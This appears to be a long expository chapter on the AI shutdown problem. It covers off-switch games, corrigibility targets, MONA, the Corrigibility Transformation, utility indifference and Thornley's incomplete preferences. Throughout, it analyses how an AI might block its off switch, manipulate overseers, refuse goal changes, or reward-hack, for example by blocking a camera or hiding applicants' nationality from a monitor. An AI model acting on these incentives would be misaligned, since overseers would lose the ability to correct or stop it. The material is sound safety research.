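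Suppose the AI assigns a 60% chance to its action being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance to its being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human knows which is true and chooses rationally, waiting for the human to decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action only when it would do harm.

The interference condition gives the same result. The human would press the switch only if the action were harmful, so V is −10. With p = 0.4 and S = 0, p(V − S) is −4, so bypassing the human loses 4.

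Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the AI than its other options. Waiting is strictly better whenever the AI assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. This result depends on the human's choice carrying information about the action. A lightning strike that cuts the AI's power carries no such information, so the AI would still do better if it were protected against lightning.

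### When the AI has learned enough

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice a tenth of the time, and the AI becomes certain that the action is worth +10. Waiting is worth 9 and acting at once is worth 10, so the AI does better by bypassing the human. The table shows how the result depends on the AI's confidence and the human's reliability.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Human's error rate | Act at once | Wait | Better option |
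|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 | Wait |
| 60% | 10% | 2 | 5 | Wait |
| 90% | 10% | 8 | 8 | Equal |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 9 | Act |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 10 | Equal |

With these payoffs, waiting beats acting at once only while the AI's confidence is lower than the human's chance of choosing correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else in the car. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler would use an off switch badly, so the car shouldn't give the toddler one. The same reasoning would apply to adults if an AI came to understand their wishes much better than they could judge its plans.

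An AI that is uncertain about its goal defers to a human because the human has information it lacks. But it can also learn by watching people, reading what they write and asking questions. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

A capable AI may not wait that long to interfere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources of information may have a reason to disable its switch, learn what the human wants and then decide. In the second row of the table, an AI that could do this reliably would get 6 instead of 5. It would therefore disable the switch while still uncertain if disabling it and learning together reduced that by less than 1.

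Developers can't easily fix this by making the AI more uncertain. If it believes that human behaviour tells it nothing about its true target, it has no reason to defer to human decisions. If it believes that no evidence could settle what that target is, it will average over the possibilities and pursue the average as though it were a fixed target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that an AI that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

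Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Defenders of the approach point out that if the AI's initial hypotheses include what people really want, it should learn the right target, and ignoring a mistaken shutdown order would then benefit people. On this view, the problem arises when the hypotheses leave out what people really want. For example, the library's system might consider only whether the staff want more maps catalogued or faster work, when they most want accurate entries. It would eventually become confident of a wrong answer and treat the staff's objections as errors.

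Critics reply that people want an off switch precisely because they may have left the right values out of the possibilities they gave the AI, and nobody knows how to specify a starting point that is sure to lead to those values. So an AI's uncertainty about what people want can't replace the off switch as protection against a badly specified target. The uncertainty can still help while people judge the AI's plans better than the AI does. That period may be short for a retargeted system, because the system may already know a great deal about what people want.

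### Deference with imperfect information

Even an AI that is still uncertain may not defer. One reason, which Neth (2025) gives in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, is that the AI may not value learning. The off-switch result resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. That theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid information that could mislead it. Exact belief revision is also computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should allow for errors in its own revisions.

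The other reason is that the AI may misread the human. Neth adapts an example of Russell's, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob always hears the answer correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only half a point more. If Rob sometimes mistakes yes for no and no for yes, asking is worth 40.5 − 41m, where m is the chance of a mistake. Booking without asking is better once m exceeds about 1.2%.

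An AI can also have good reason to bypass a rational human when it knows something the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes a person who wants an AI to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the AI knows which version the deletion code is written for. Running modern code on the old system would crash the computer. If the AI always asks first, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. If the AI asks only when it has one kind of code, the person can tell from the request which kind it is. The best policy can therefore be to run some code without asking. The AI does this for the person's benefit, but the person loses the chance to stop it.

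A target that covers many people's welfare creates another gap, because only a few of them can shut the system down. Clark points out that such a system has no reason to destroy the people it serves, but may still have a reason to manipulate the few who could override it. Suppose ten people oversee a system meant to benefit a million, and everyone's welfare counts equally. If manipulation harms only the overseers, the loss is at most their entire welfare, or one hundred-thousandth of the total. A system that was sure of its plan would accept this loss if avoiding an override raised everyone else's combined welfare by slightly more. Clark notes that the argument fails for a system that expects its overseers to catch real mistakes, because manipulating them would remove that benefit.

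### Doing what the human says

A system with pure deference as its target aims only to do, or stop doing, what a designated human says. Learning more about the human's wishes doesn't weaken this deference, because the system follows an instruction whether or not the human is right to give it. Clark agrees that a system whose final goal is obedience lacks the usual incentive to avoid an override, but notes that it takes on the human's errors. If the staff mistakenly told the library's system to delete the catalogue, it would do so.

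How the target scores obedience also matters. Suppose it counts every instruction the system ever carries out. The staff would give 50 more if they left the system running (V = 50), and obeying an order to shut down would score 1 (S = 1). With a 20% chance of such an order, the expected loss is 9.8. The system would stop if told to, since disobeying would score nothing, but it would have a strong reason to keep the staff from giving the order, for example by making itself indispensable.

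A target that only penalises disobedience avoids this problem, but the system can't disobey an instruction it never receives, so blocking instructions scores as well as obeying them. To prevent both problems, the target has to cover how the system treats the human's ability to give instructions, as well as how it responds to them.

### Keeping the human able to correct it

In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed that an AI system's one overriding objective should be to empower a designated person or group, the principal, to understand, guide, modify and control it. As *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) summarises the proposal, the system would explain its reasoning, point out its own possible flaws and ask before doing anything irreversible.

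This objective leads the system to obey, as one of their examples shows. The principal tells the system to draw pictures of cats. The system checks for harmful side effects and starts drawing, even though cat pictures don't affect anyone's power to correct an AI. It obeys because spoken commands are one of the ways the principal corrects it, and ignoring even one would weaken them.

In another example, the system finds a refrigerator door open and closes it without being told to, because the principal can easily let the food get warm later but can't undo spoilage. It then reports what it did, in case the door was open for a reason.

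Harms makes several arguments for giving a system this target and no other:

- **It redirects the convergent subgoals.** The system protects itself only to remain available to the principal, so an order to shut down overrides self-protection.
- **It is simpler than human values.** Training or retargeting is therefore more likely to get close to it.
- **Mistakes may be recoverable.** A system that is mostly corrigible should let people find and fix the remaining faults, or even help them. A system with slightly wrong values would defend those values.
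- **Other goals would compete with it.** If the system also valued, say, ethical behaviour, it could resist correction in order to protect its flawed idea of ethics.

The proposal makes the choice of principal very important, because Harms thinks a corrigible system told to build a biological weapon should check that the principal understands the consequences, and then build it. He also takes seriously the argument that pressure towards competence works against corrigibility, though in 2024 he knew of no published experiment that demonstrated this.

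### The flaw in Harms's formula

Harms also tried to express the target mathematically, and in 2025 he reported that his formula would reward an AI for ruining the world. The formula measured a person's power by how much better things turn out, by some set of values, when the person's actions express those values than when they express others. In a simplified version, let f(x, y) be the outcome the AI brings about when the person's real values are x and their request expresses values y. The AI maximises the average of

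v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))

where v and v′ are two sets of values drawn independently from the same distribution, and v(...) is the value of an outcome according to v.

Harms expected the AI to score best by doing whatever the request expressed. But in the subtracted term, the request always matches the person's real values, so the AI gains by making outcomes terrible when the two match. If v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel, so the AI loses nothing in that case.

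Suppose the staff want either maps or letters catalogued, with equal probability, and the right work is worth 1 and the wrong work 0. An AI that follows every request scores 1 when v and v′ differ and 0 when they are the same, for an average of 0.5. A second AI follows only requests that don't match the staff's real wishes, and otherwise causes a disaster worth −10 by either set of values. It scores 1 − (−10) = 11 when v and v′ differ, so its average is 5.5. Real requests usually match what people want, so this AI would usually cause the disaster.

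Dropping the subtracted term removes the reward for disaster. But when a request is ambiguous, the new formula favours actions that suit most values, and these may include gathering power. Harms concluded that the original formula was useful only as a cautionary tale. A developer who retargets a search would avoid this mistake by pointing it at the system's own concept of corrigibility instead of writing a formula. The developer would still have to check that the concept doesn't contain a similar mistake.

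Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best single target, but he has become less confident that developers could approach it by gradual correction. A system that behaves almost corrigibly may need a completely different internal design to become fully corrigible. Testing may also stop revealing faults before they are gone.

### How much deference is enough

Harms's warning about competing goals can be checked with a simple calculation. Let w be the share of a target's weight that goes to deference, so that the task has the remaining 1 − w. Suppose that deference gives a reward of 1 for leaving the switch alone and that blocking it costs nothing, so c = 0. The two options are then worth:

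Leaving the switch alone: w + (1 − w)[(1 − p)V + pS]

Blocking the switch: (1 − w)V

Blocking wins when

(1 − w)p(V − S) > w

To prevent blocking, w must therefore exceed L/(1 + L), where L = p(V − S) is the task's expected loss from shutdown. In the library example, with a 20% chance of shutdown and nothing gained after it, the results are:

| Maps | Expected loss, p(V − S) | Share of weight that deference needs |
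|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | More than two thirds |
| 100,000 | 20 | More than 95.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | More than 99.5% |

A system with 99% of its weight on deference would still block the switch if it had more than 495,000 maps to catalogue. If the size of the task has no limit, any weight below 100% will be too low for some tasks.

One solution is to limit the stakes. If the task can never be worth more than 10 in total and shutdown is never worth less than 0, the expected loss can't exceed 10, and a share above 10/11, or about 91%, is enough for every job. The limit has to cover all the system's work together. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a bonus for complying with shutdown must exceed the most the system could gain from its task by not complying. If the system weighs several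 tasks together, the bonus has to grow with their number.

Benavoli and colleagues instead recommend ranking compliance strictly above the task. The system first compares its options by whether they comply with the human's decision about shutdown, and considers the task only to choose between options that are equal in this respect, so no amount of cataloguing can outweigh compliance. The system must also prefer shutdown if the human has ordered it to stop, and continued work otherwise. If the training examples leave out the human's decision, the system may learn to always prefer one or the other, and then try to prevent or cause shutdown regardless of what people want.

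A strict order of priorities works best when the top priority is a yes-or-no question. If it is a matter of degree, the system may never reach the task. For example, a system whose first priority was to maximise the chance that its off switch works could always test the switch once more before cataloguing a map. Benavoli and colleagues describe a similar problem with a strict rule against killing, which could forbid a robot to drive because any journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, for example by keeping a pilot on board in case the autopilot shuts off.

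### Nayebi's ordered goals

The most detailed attempt to build such an order comes from Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The system's score is a weighted sum of five parts, with the largest weight on the first and the smallest on the last:

1. **Deference.** The system scores +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
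2. **Access to the switch.** It loses points for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It scores +1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses points for actions that change how well various other goals could be achieved, which discourages irreversible steps.
5. **The task.** This is worth at most B, and never less than −B.

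The weights, α₁ to α₅, must also satisfy three conditions, where k is the size of the smallest penalty for impact:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/k)α₅

For example, if B = 1 and k = 0.5, the weights 12, 8, 7, 6 and 1 are large enough. If the task could be worth 100 instead, α₄ alone would have to be more than 400 times α₅. The order therefore depends on the stakes being limited, as in the calculation above.

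Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, under every optimal policy with such weights, the AI waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. This holds even if the human makes mistakes or the human and the AI have different information, so the result covers cases where an AI that pursued only the human's wishes would stop deferring. A 2026 version of the paper adds a penalty if the system changes its own goals or their weights.

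The first part of the score directly rewards waiting, which makes the result less surprising. Nayebi proves that the other parts can't outweigh that reward. A practical drawback of the guarantee is that the system asks for approval whenever it can, so the library's staff might have to approve every map.

Nayebi extends the result to systems that learn the five parts imperfectly. In one round, the probability of a safety failure is at most C(e + 4m), where e is how far the system's planning falls short of the best possible and m is the largest error in its learned score. C depends on the margin by which the weights meet the three conditions. For the weights in the example, C is about 1.67, so keeping the risk below 1% requires e + 4m to be below 0.006, even though the weights add up to 34. The bound also holds only if the learned score is nearly right in every possible situation, while ordinary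 testing measures its accuracy only in the situations tested.

The guarantee is much weaker for games with many rounds. The theorem requires each safety margin to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin for low impact is always smaller than α₄, and the conditions on the weights make M more than 4.5 times α₄, so the requirement can hold only if γ is below 0.1. Each round then counts for less than a tenth as much as the one before. The bound on the probability of failure also grows more than tenfold with each extra round, so over five rounds it multiplies the effect of any error by more than 11,000.

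The proof doesn't cover a system that places much value on the future, but this doesn't show that the design would fail over many rounds. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but no choice of weights satisfies the theorem's condition once γ reaches 0.1.

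## Targets with a short time horizon

If a planner's target gives no value to anything after shutdown, V and S are equal, and the search gains nothing by keeping people away from the switch. For example, a library system whose target counted only the maps it catalogued before closing time would have no reason to prevent a shutdown at closing time, however many maps remained. Alignment researchers call a target with a very short time horizon myopic.

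### Discounting the future and cutting it off

Developers could shorten a target's horizon gradually, by discounting later rewards, or set a point after which nothing counts. Suppose the system would earn one unit of value at every step after a possible shutdown. With a discount factor of γ, the amount at stake is

V − S = γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

The table applies the interference condition with a 20% chance of shutdown.

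| Target | V − S | Expected loss, 0.2(V − S) | Best plan if blocking costs 1 | Best plan if blocking costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 | Block | Block |
| γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Leave it alone | Block |
| γ = 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.09 | Leave it alone | Leave it alone |
| Horizon ends before shutdown | 0 | 0 | Leave it alone | Leave it alone |

Blocking shutdown is worthwhile whenever γ is greater than c/(c + p). If blocking reduces reward by only 0.01, even a discount factor of 0.05 is above this threshold. Discounting therefore weakens the incentive to block, but blocking is still worthwhile if it reduces reward by a small enough amount. Only a horizon that ends before shutdown takes effect removes the incentive completely.

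A short time horizon doesn't give the system any reason to protect the shutdown switch, though. If the quickest way to power a second scanner today is to unplug the shutdown circuit, the system will unplug it.

### Agents that seek approval for each action

In 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Before each action, such an agent estimates how highly its human overseer would rate each option after considering it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating.

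An agent like this can still contribute to long projects, because the overseer can rate an action highly if it will be useful next year. In the library, it would scan a map because the librarian would approve, and it would block the off switch only if the librarian would approve of that too.

Christiano expects mistakes in this design to be relatively harmless. An overseer who rated actions carelessly would get careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users and hide the problem from them. But an agent with this design can use its abilities only where the overseer can recognise their value. In chess, it would play the moves that the overseer thinks are good, even if it knew better ones.

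The ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives across.

Predicting the ratings may take planning. The agent might run an internal search whose target is to make accurate predictions, and avoiding interruption could help the search meet that target. Christiano proposes making the internal decisions approval-directed as well, so that the agent performs a calculation because the overseer would approve of it. Working out what the overseer would approve of also takes calculation, so this rule can't apply at every level, and at the lowest level the agent just follows its program.

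### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a related idea into a training method. Its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and its purpose is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through a series of steps that its developers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a in state s that maximises

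r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with a rating from an overseer:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training then gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to make its present action look better to the overseer than it is.

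They compared the two methods in three environments:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With MONA, it scored lower in training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Loan applications.** A model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the new version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, which a monitor failed to catch. With MONA, its decisions were about as good as they could be without that information.
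- **Camera Dropbox.** An agent on a small grid earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 at every step. A camera ended the run when it saw a box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with a box so that it could score twice.

Camera Dropbox is the most relevant to shutdown, because the agent blocks the camera to keep the run from ending. The reward for a second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, so it easily outweighs the penalty for a detour to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analyses the released results for a neural network agent. With ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time. With MONA, it never did so, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. When Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon in a simpler version of the agent, it became more likely to block the camera.

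These results depended on approval calculated from a policy already known to behave well. Heath also tried approval that a model had learned from examples, which is closer to what developers would have in practice. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training, since the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

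A short horizon can also fail if the approval depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan test, a second model that did not change during training made the decision, and the approval the first model received depended on how good that decision was. The first model again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through its tone. It learned to influence the second model's decision even though its approval did not depend on its own later actions.

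### The Corrigibility Transformation

MONA gets its foresight from the overseer, so the system may lose the benefit of its own. The Corrigibility Transformation, which Hudson published in October 2025, is an attempt to keep that benefit. It pays the system for each action according to the system's own prediction of long-run reward, and counts nothing after that payment. But a prediction of long-run reward is higher if the off switch no longer works, so this alone would bring back the incentive to block it. The construction deals with that as follows:

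1. The developers give the system a free way to refuse shutdown. Each time it acts, it also decides whether to accept or refuse any order that arrives. Paying to block the switch is then wasteful.
2. For each action, the system predicts its long-run reward if it were to refuse all such orders.
3. The system receives that predicted amount as its reward, whether it actually chooses to refuse or accept.
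4. It also receives a small bonus, δ, for choosing to accept.

If Q(s, a, refuse) is the prediction in step 2, the new reward is

Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the system accepts, and Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses

Take the library system with 10,000 maps, a 20% chance of shutdown and a cost of 1 for blocking the switch. With a bonus of 0.5, its four options have these values:

| Option | Original target | Transformed target |
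|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone, refuse orders | **10** | 10 |
| Block the switch, refuse orders | 9 | 9 |
| Block the switch, accept orders | 9 | 9.5 |
| Leave the switch alone, accept orders | 8 | **10.5** |

The system now does best by accepting shutdown rather than refusing it, and it still catalogues maps the same way. The bonus doesn't depend on whether an order arrives, so the system has no reason to provoke one. The system also receives its reward before the action takes effect, so it can't earn more by using the action to change its own beliefs or goals.

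Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that isn't about the system's own goals, and that until an order arrives, the system does as well at its original goal as it did without the transformation. The proof assumes that the rest of the world responds to the system in the same way whichever goal it has. Blocking an order must also make the system do at least slightly worse at its goal, because otherwise blocking would tie with the best option.

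The result covers only orders sent through channels the developers have designated. If the official button failed and the staff tried to unplug the system, it might still try to stop them. The predictions also have to describe something that can really happen. In a companion post, *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Hudson says that the system must therefore refuse some orders during training. Developers would be making the system able to refuse shutdown and relying on its target to keep it from doing so.

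Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in two grid games. In the first, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal, and each tile had a 90% chance of shutting it down. Only one tile's shutdown counted as a proper order. The agent could press buttons to disable the tiles and could also refuse the proper order.

Across 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted the proper shutdown 89% of the time, or 92% when the other tile was already off, which is nearly every time the order came. Every other type of agent accepted it less than 10% of the time, including one that earned a large reward for doing so. Agents that could not refuse often disabled the proper tile instead, in 63% of runs with both tiles on and 80% with only the proper tile on.

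The second game tested whether agents would accept a change of goal. The agent earned rewards for picking any fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an order to switch to picking only ripe fruit. Ordinary agents refused the change in about 95% of test runs, while agents with the transformed goal accepted it in 95–98%. Agents that were instead given a large reward for accepting did so almost as often where fruit was plentiful (96%), but less often where it was scarce (74%).

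In a 2026 version of the paper, Hudson also tested language models on coding tasks. The models accepted shutdown and goal changes, and still performed well when no change occurred. Hudson gave them the transformed goal in a prompt, so the test shows that they can follow such a goal when told to, but doesn't show that training would instil it.

### Who plans the long projects

A system that ignores the future will do badly at anything that takes a long time, unless something else supplies the foresight. With MONA, the overseer supplies it, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this may reduce performance. They cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes they think people can usually detect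 and correct. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues more broadly that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance.

The loss depends on how good the approval is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect approval would produce the best possible policy. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the system will do at least as well as that expert.

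Critics of short-sighted training argue that approval from an overseer who judges actions well would also bring back the original problem. Suppose the overseer approves of actions according to how many berries they will eventually yield. Staying switched on and gaining resources both lead to more berries, so the overseer would rate both highly, and the long-term goal would now be in the ratings instead of the system.

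Defenders reply that a person who saw the system trying to seize power would disapprove, however many berries it promised. This reply holds as long as the overseer recognises what an action will do. A librarian might approve a backup battery as protection against power cuts without realising that it would keep the system running after someone turned it off at the wall. The system would have a reason to make its proposal look as good as possible, even though it wouldn't be proposing the battery in order to survive.

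Hudson's method avoids this dependence on the overseer's foresight. In theory it does not reduce performance, although learning the predictions may take more computing power or data.

### Short runs that serve a long goal

A planner that calls itself can have different horizons at different levels. Suppose the outermost call's target is to catalogue all 10,000 maps, and each run beneath it plans only for the next hour. If shutdown threatens the whole project, the outermost call can set "keep the switch covered for the next hour" as a subproblem. The run that receives this subproblem will solve it even though finishing the project isn't part of its own target. The short horizon therefore has to apply to the outermost call.

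Alternatively, developers could give the system a new outermost target each morning, such as cataloguing that day's maps. Whoever set the daily targets would then hold the long-term plan. If the library's staff set them, no part of the system would have a target that depended on the next day. If another AI system set them, that system's time horizon would matter instead.

A series of short runs might also cooperate. Suppose each day's run scores 1 if the system is on and 0 if it is off, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch the system off overnight. A run can prevent this by guarding the switch, which lowers its own score by 0.1. A run that considers only the effects of its own action won't guard the switch, because only the next run benefits. But suppose every run follows the rule that would give the highest average score if all runs followed it. The average is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9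 if they all guard the switch and 0.8 if none do, so they all guard it.

Hudson's proof assumes that agents follow causal decision theory, which means they choose actions based on what those actions cause. In the comments on the companion post, a reader objected that reinforcement learning adjusts a general rule for action, so it may favour agents that think in terms of rules. Hudson replied that training would probably favour causal reasoning and that developers could train for it directly, but worried that this might not be robust.

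### When shutdown comes within the horizon

A planner with a short horizon can still gain by blocking a shutdown that takes effect before the horizon ends. If each remaining step gives a reward of 1 and the chance of shutdown is 20%, blocking that reduces the reward by 1 is worthwhile when more than five steps remain. If blocking reduces the reward by only 0.1, one remaining step is enough. A system that always planned a week ahead would always have an incentive to prevent a shutdown the next day, because its horizon would move forward each day.

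Developers could make each step very short and let shutdown take effect only between steps. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step too short for the system to do unacceptable damage, but warn that this could be very restrictive for a system much more capable than people. An emergency stop also has to work in the middle of a step. Hudson's 2026 paper reports that the transformed goals give agents an incentive to allow this kind of override.

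### Whether short-sighted training produces a short-sighted target

Even if training rewards only the next step, the trained system may have goals about what happens later. Language models learn largely by predicting one word at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. In a report on AI systems that might fake good behaviour to gain power, Joe Carlsmith argues that goals reaching beyond the training period become more likely when developers train for long-term results, even if they use short tasks. This could apply to MONA, which rewards each step for its expected long-term usefulness, because a system could learn to value that usefulness for its own sake.

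Defenders of short-sighted training largely accept this point. They argue that its main advantage is a lower risk that a small mistake will reward a catastrophe, compared with a small mistake in a long-term reward. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes an incentive that ordinary training would create, and note that a system might still hack its rewards because of a character its developers gave it.

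Hudson is more optimistic about the transformed goals, because training on them rewards accepting orders at every step and never rewards giving something up to avoid one. The system could therefore learn to accept correction before it developed any long-term goals. The reader who raised the objection about decision theory also doubted that trained systems pursue reward. Hudson agreed that they might not, but thought that future systems would become more goal-directed and that the training would reinforce acceptance in either case.

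Retargeting could avoid this difficulty if developers could write the horizon directly into the target. But rules of thumb can remain after a target is replaced, and some may include estimates of value in the more distant future. If the search used those estimates to score plans for a one-day target, it could still favour plans that keep the planner switched on after the day ends. Developers would have to remove the distant future from both the estimates and the target.

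## Targets that are neutral about shutdown

Unlike a target with a short time horizon, a neutral target gives value to later work, but the planner gains nothing by making a longer run more likely. The library's system could then plan a ten-year cataloguing project without interfering with the off switch.

### Compensation for being switched off

The oldest proposal of this kind is utility indifference, devised by Stuart Armstrong. Soares and colleagues study an agent with one utility function that applies if nobody presses the shutdown button and another that rewards shutting down if somebody does. The agent will try to prevent a press if the reward for shutting down is too small, and to cause one if the reward is too large.

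Utility indifference adds a correction term that keeps S equal to V. With 10,000 maps, shutdown would then be worth 10 instead of 0. Leaving the switch alone scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10, and blocking it scores 9. The correction has to change whenever V does. If the collection grew to 20,000 maps and S stayed at 10, the expected loss from shutdown would be 0.2 × (20 − 10) = 2, and blocking would be worthwhile again.

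When S equals V, a plan's score is (1 − p)V + pV, which equals V. The probability of shutdown doesn't affect the score, so the agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button. It therefore has no reason to repair a broken switch. If the repair took as long as cataloguing 100 maps, repairing the switch would score 9.9 and ignoring it 10. Carey and Everitt note that such an agent also has no reason to make sure it receives the correct instruction, or to avoid building other agents that resist correction.

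A later version, causal indifference, fixes some of this. The agent scores each plan as though something beyond its influence decided whether the instruction to stop arrives. It still gains nothing by influencing the instruction, but it now has to prepare both for being told to stop and for not being told to, so it keeps itself able to shut down. However, it still has no reason to keep people properly informed, so they may give the wrong instruction.

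### Shutdown as the only goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose making shutdown an AI's only final goal, rather than making the AI neutral about it. Developers would then put obstacles in the AI's way. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe and open the safe once the AI had done enough useful work. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off, so the goal also works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

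Goldstein and Robinson think shutdown is easier to define and reward than something like human flourishing. The goal of shutting down also avoids a problem with goals that an AI can never be sure it has reached. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips might keep using up resources to check that it had really made them, but an AI can't keep checking whether it has shut down once it has done so.

The main worry is still that an AI unable to reach the shutdown button may manipulate or frighten people into pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure ends with the AI switched off, so developers can redesign the obstacles and try again. Developers could also respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, cutting the AI's computing power until it could do almost nothing but was not quite off. Misbehaving would then serve the AI's goal less well than doing the work.

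Both replies work only if the first attempt at manipulation does limited damage. Goldstein and Robinson accept that suitable obstacles might be impossible to design for a superintelligent AI, though they doubt this would be easy to show. They also acknowledge that the AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. A system retargeted to seek shutdown might therefore be easy to switch off but hard to retarget again.

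### Why a lack of preference is fragile

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves how little room there is between resisting shutdown and seeking it. The agent in the first theorem can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press. The theorem makes six assumptions:

1. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
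2. It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do next.
3. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.
4. It doesn't care about moving probability between prospects it considers equally good.
5. Its preferences are transitive.
6. If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

Such an agent reliably prevents a press if it prefers the prospect with the button unpressed, and causes one if it prefers the prospect with the button pressed. Under the third and fourth assumptions, all three actions are gambles between these two prospects. Preventing a press gives the unpressed prospect its highest probability, so by the sixth assumption an agent that prefers that prospect will choose prevention.

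This result does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two prospects, but a second theorem shows that such cases are rare if the agent's preferences are complete. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. When it considers two options equal, the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and it prefers more facts to fewer in each. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them.

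Tampering usually takes time or other resources, but a third theorem shows that patient agents will sometimes spend them. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, and places no value on a step with no discoveries. It will then give up 50 facts now if that prevents a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101 facts. More patient agents will give up more, and an agent with no patience would be of little use.

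An agent can avoid these results only by violating at least one of the assumptions. Agents with Armstrong's correction term violate the first. Thornley proposes making the agent's preferences incomplete.

### Comparing only runs of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) recommends training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run lasts until the agent shuts down. Such an agent may strongly prefer one ten-hour run to another, but it has no preference between any ten-hour run and any twenty-hour run. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses that option over the other, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

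People's preferences can have gaps like this. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. A large enough change, such as adding raisins to the mint, would make them prefer pistachio. But no improvement is large enough to make Thornley's agents prefer a run of one length to a run of another.

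The effect on shutdown appears when the agent can only influence how long its run will be. Suppose it collects coins and can accept a cost of one coin to make a long run more likely:

| Option | Coins in a short run | Coins in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 2 | 5 | 50% | 3.5 |
| Block the switch | 1 | 4 | 90% | 3.7 |

An agent that maximised expected coins would block the shutdown switch. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. Blocking gives it 1 coin instead of 2 in a short run and 4 instead of 5 in a long run, so it leaves the switch alone. It would still do so if the long run were worth more, as long as blocking lost it a coin at each length.

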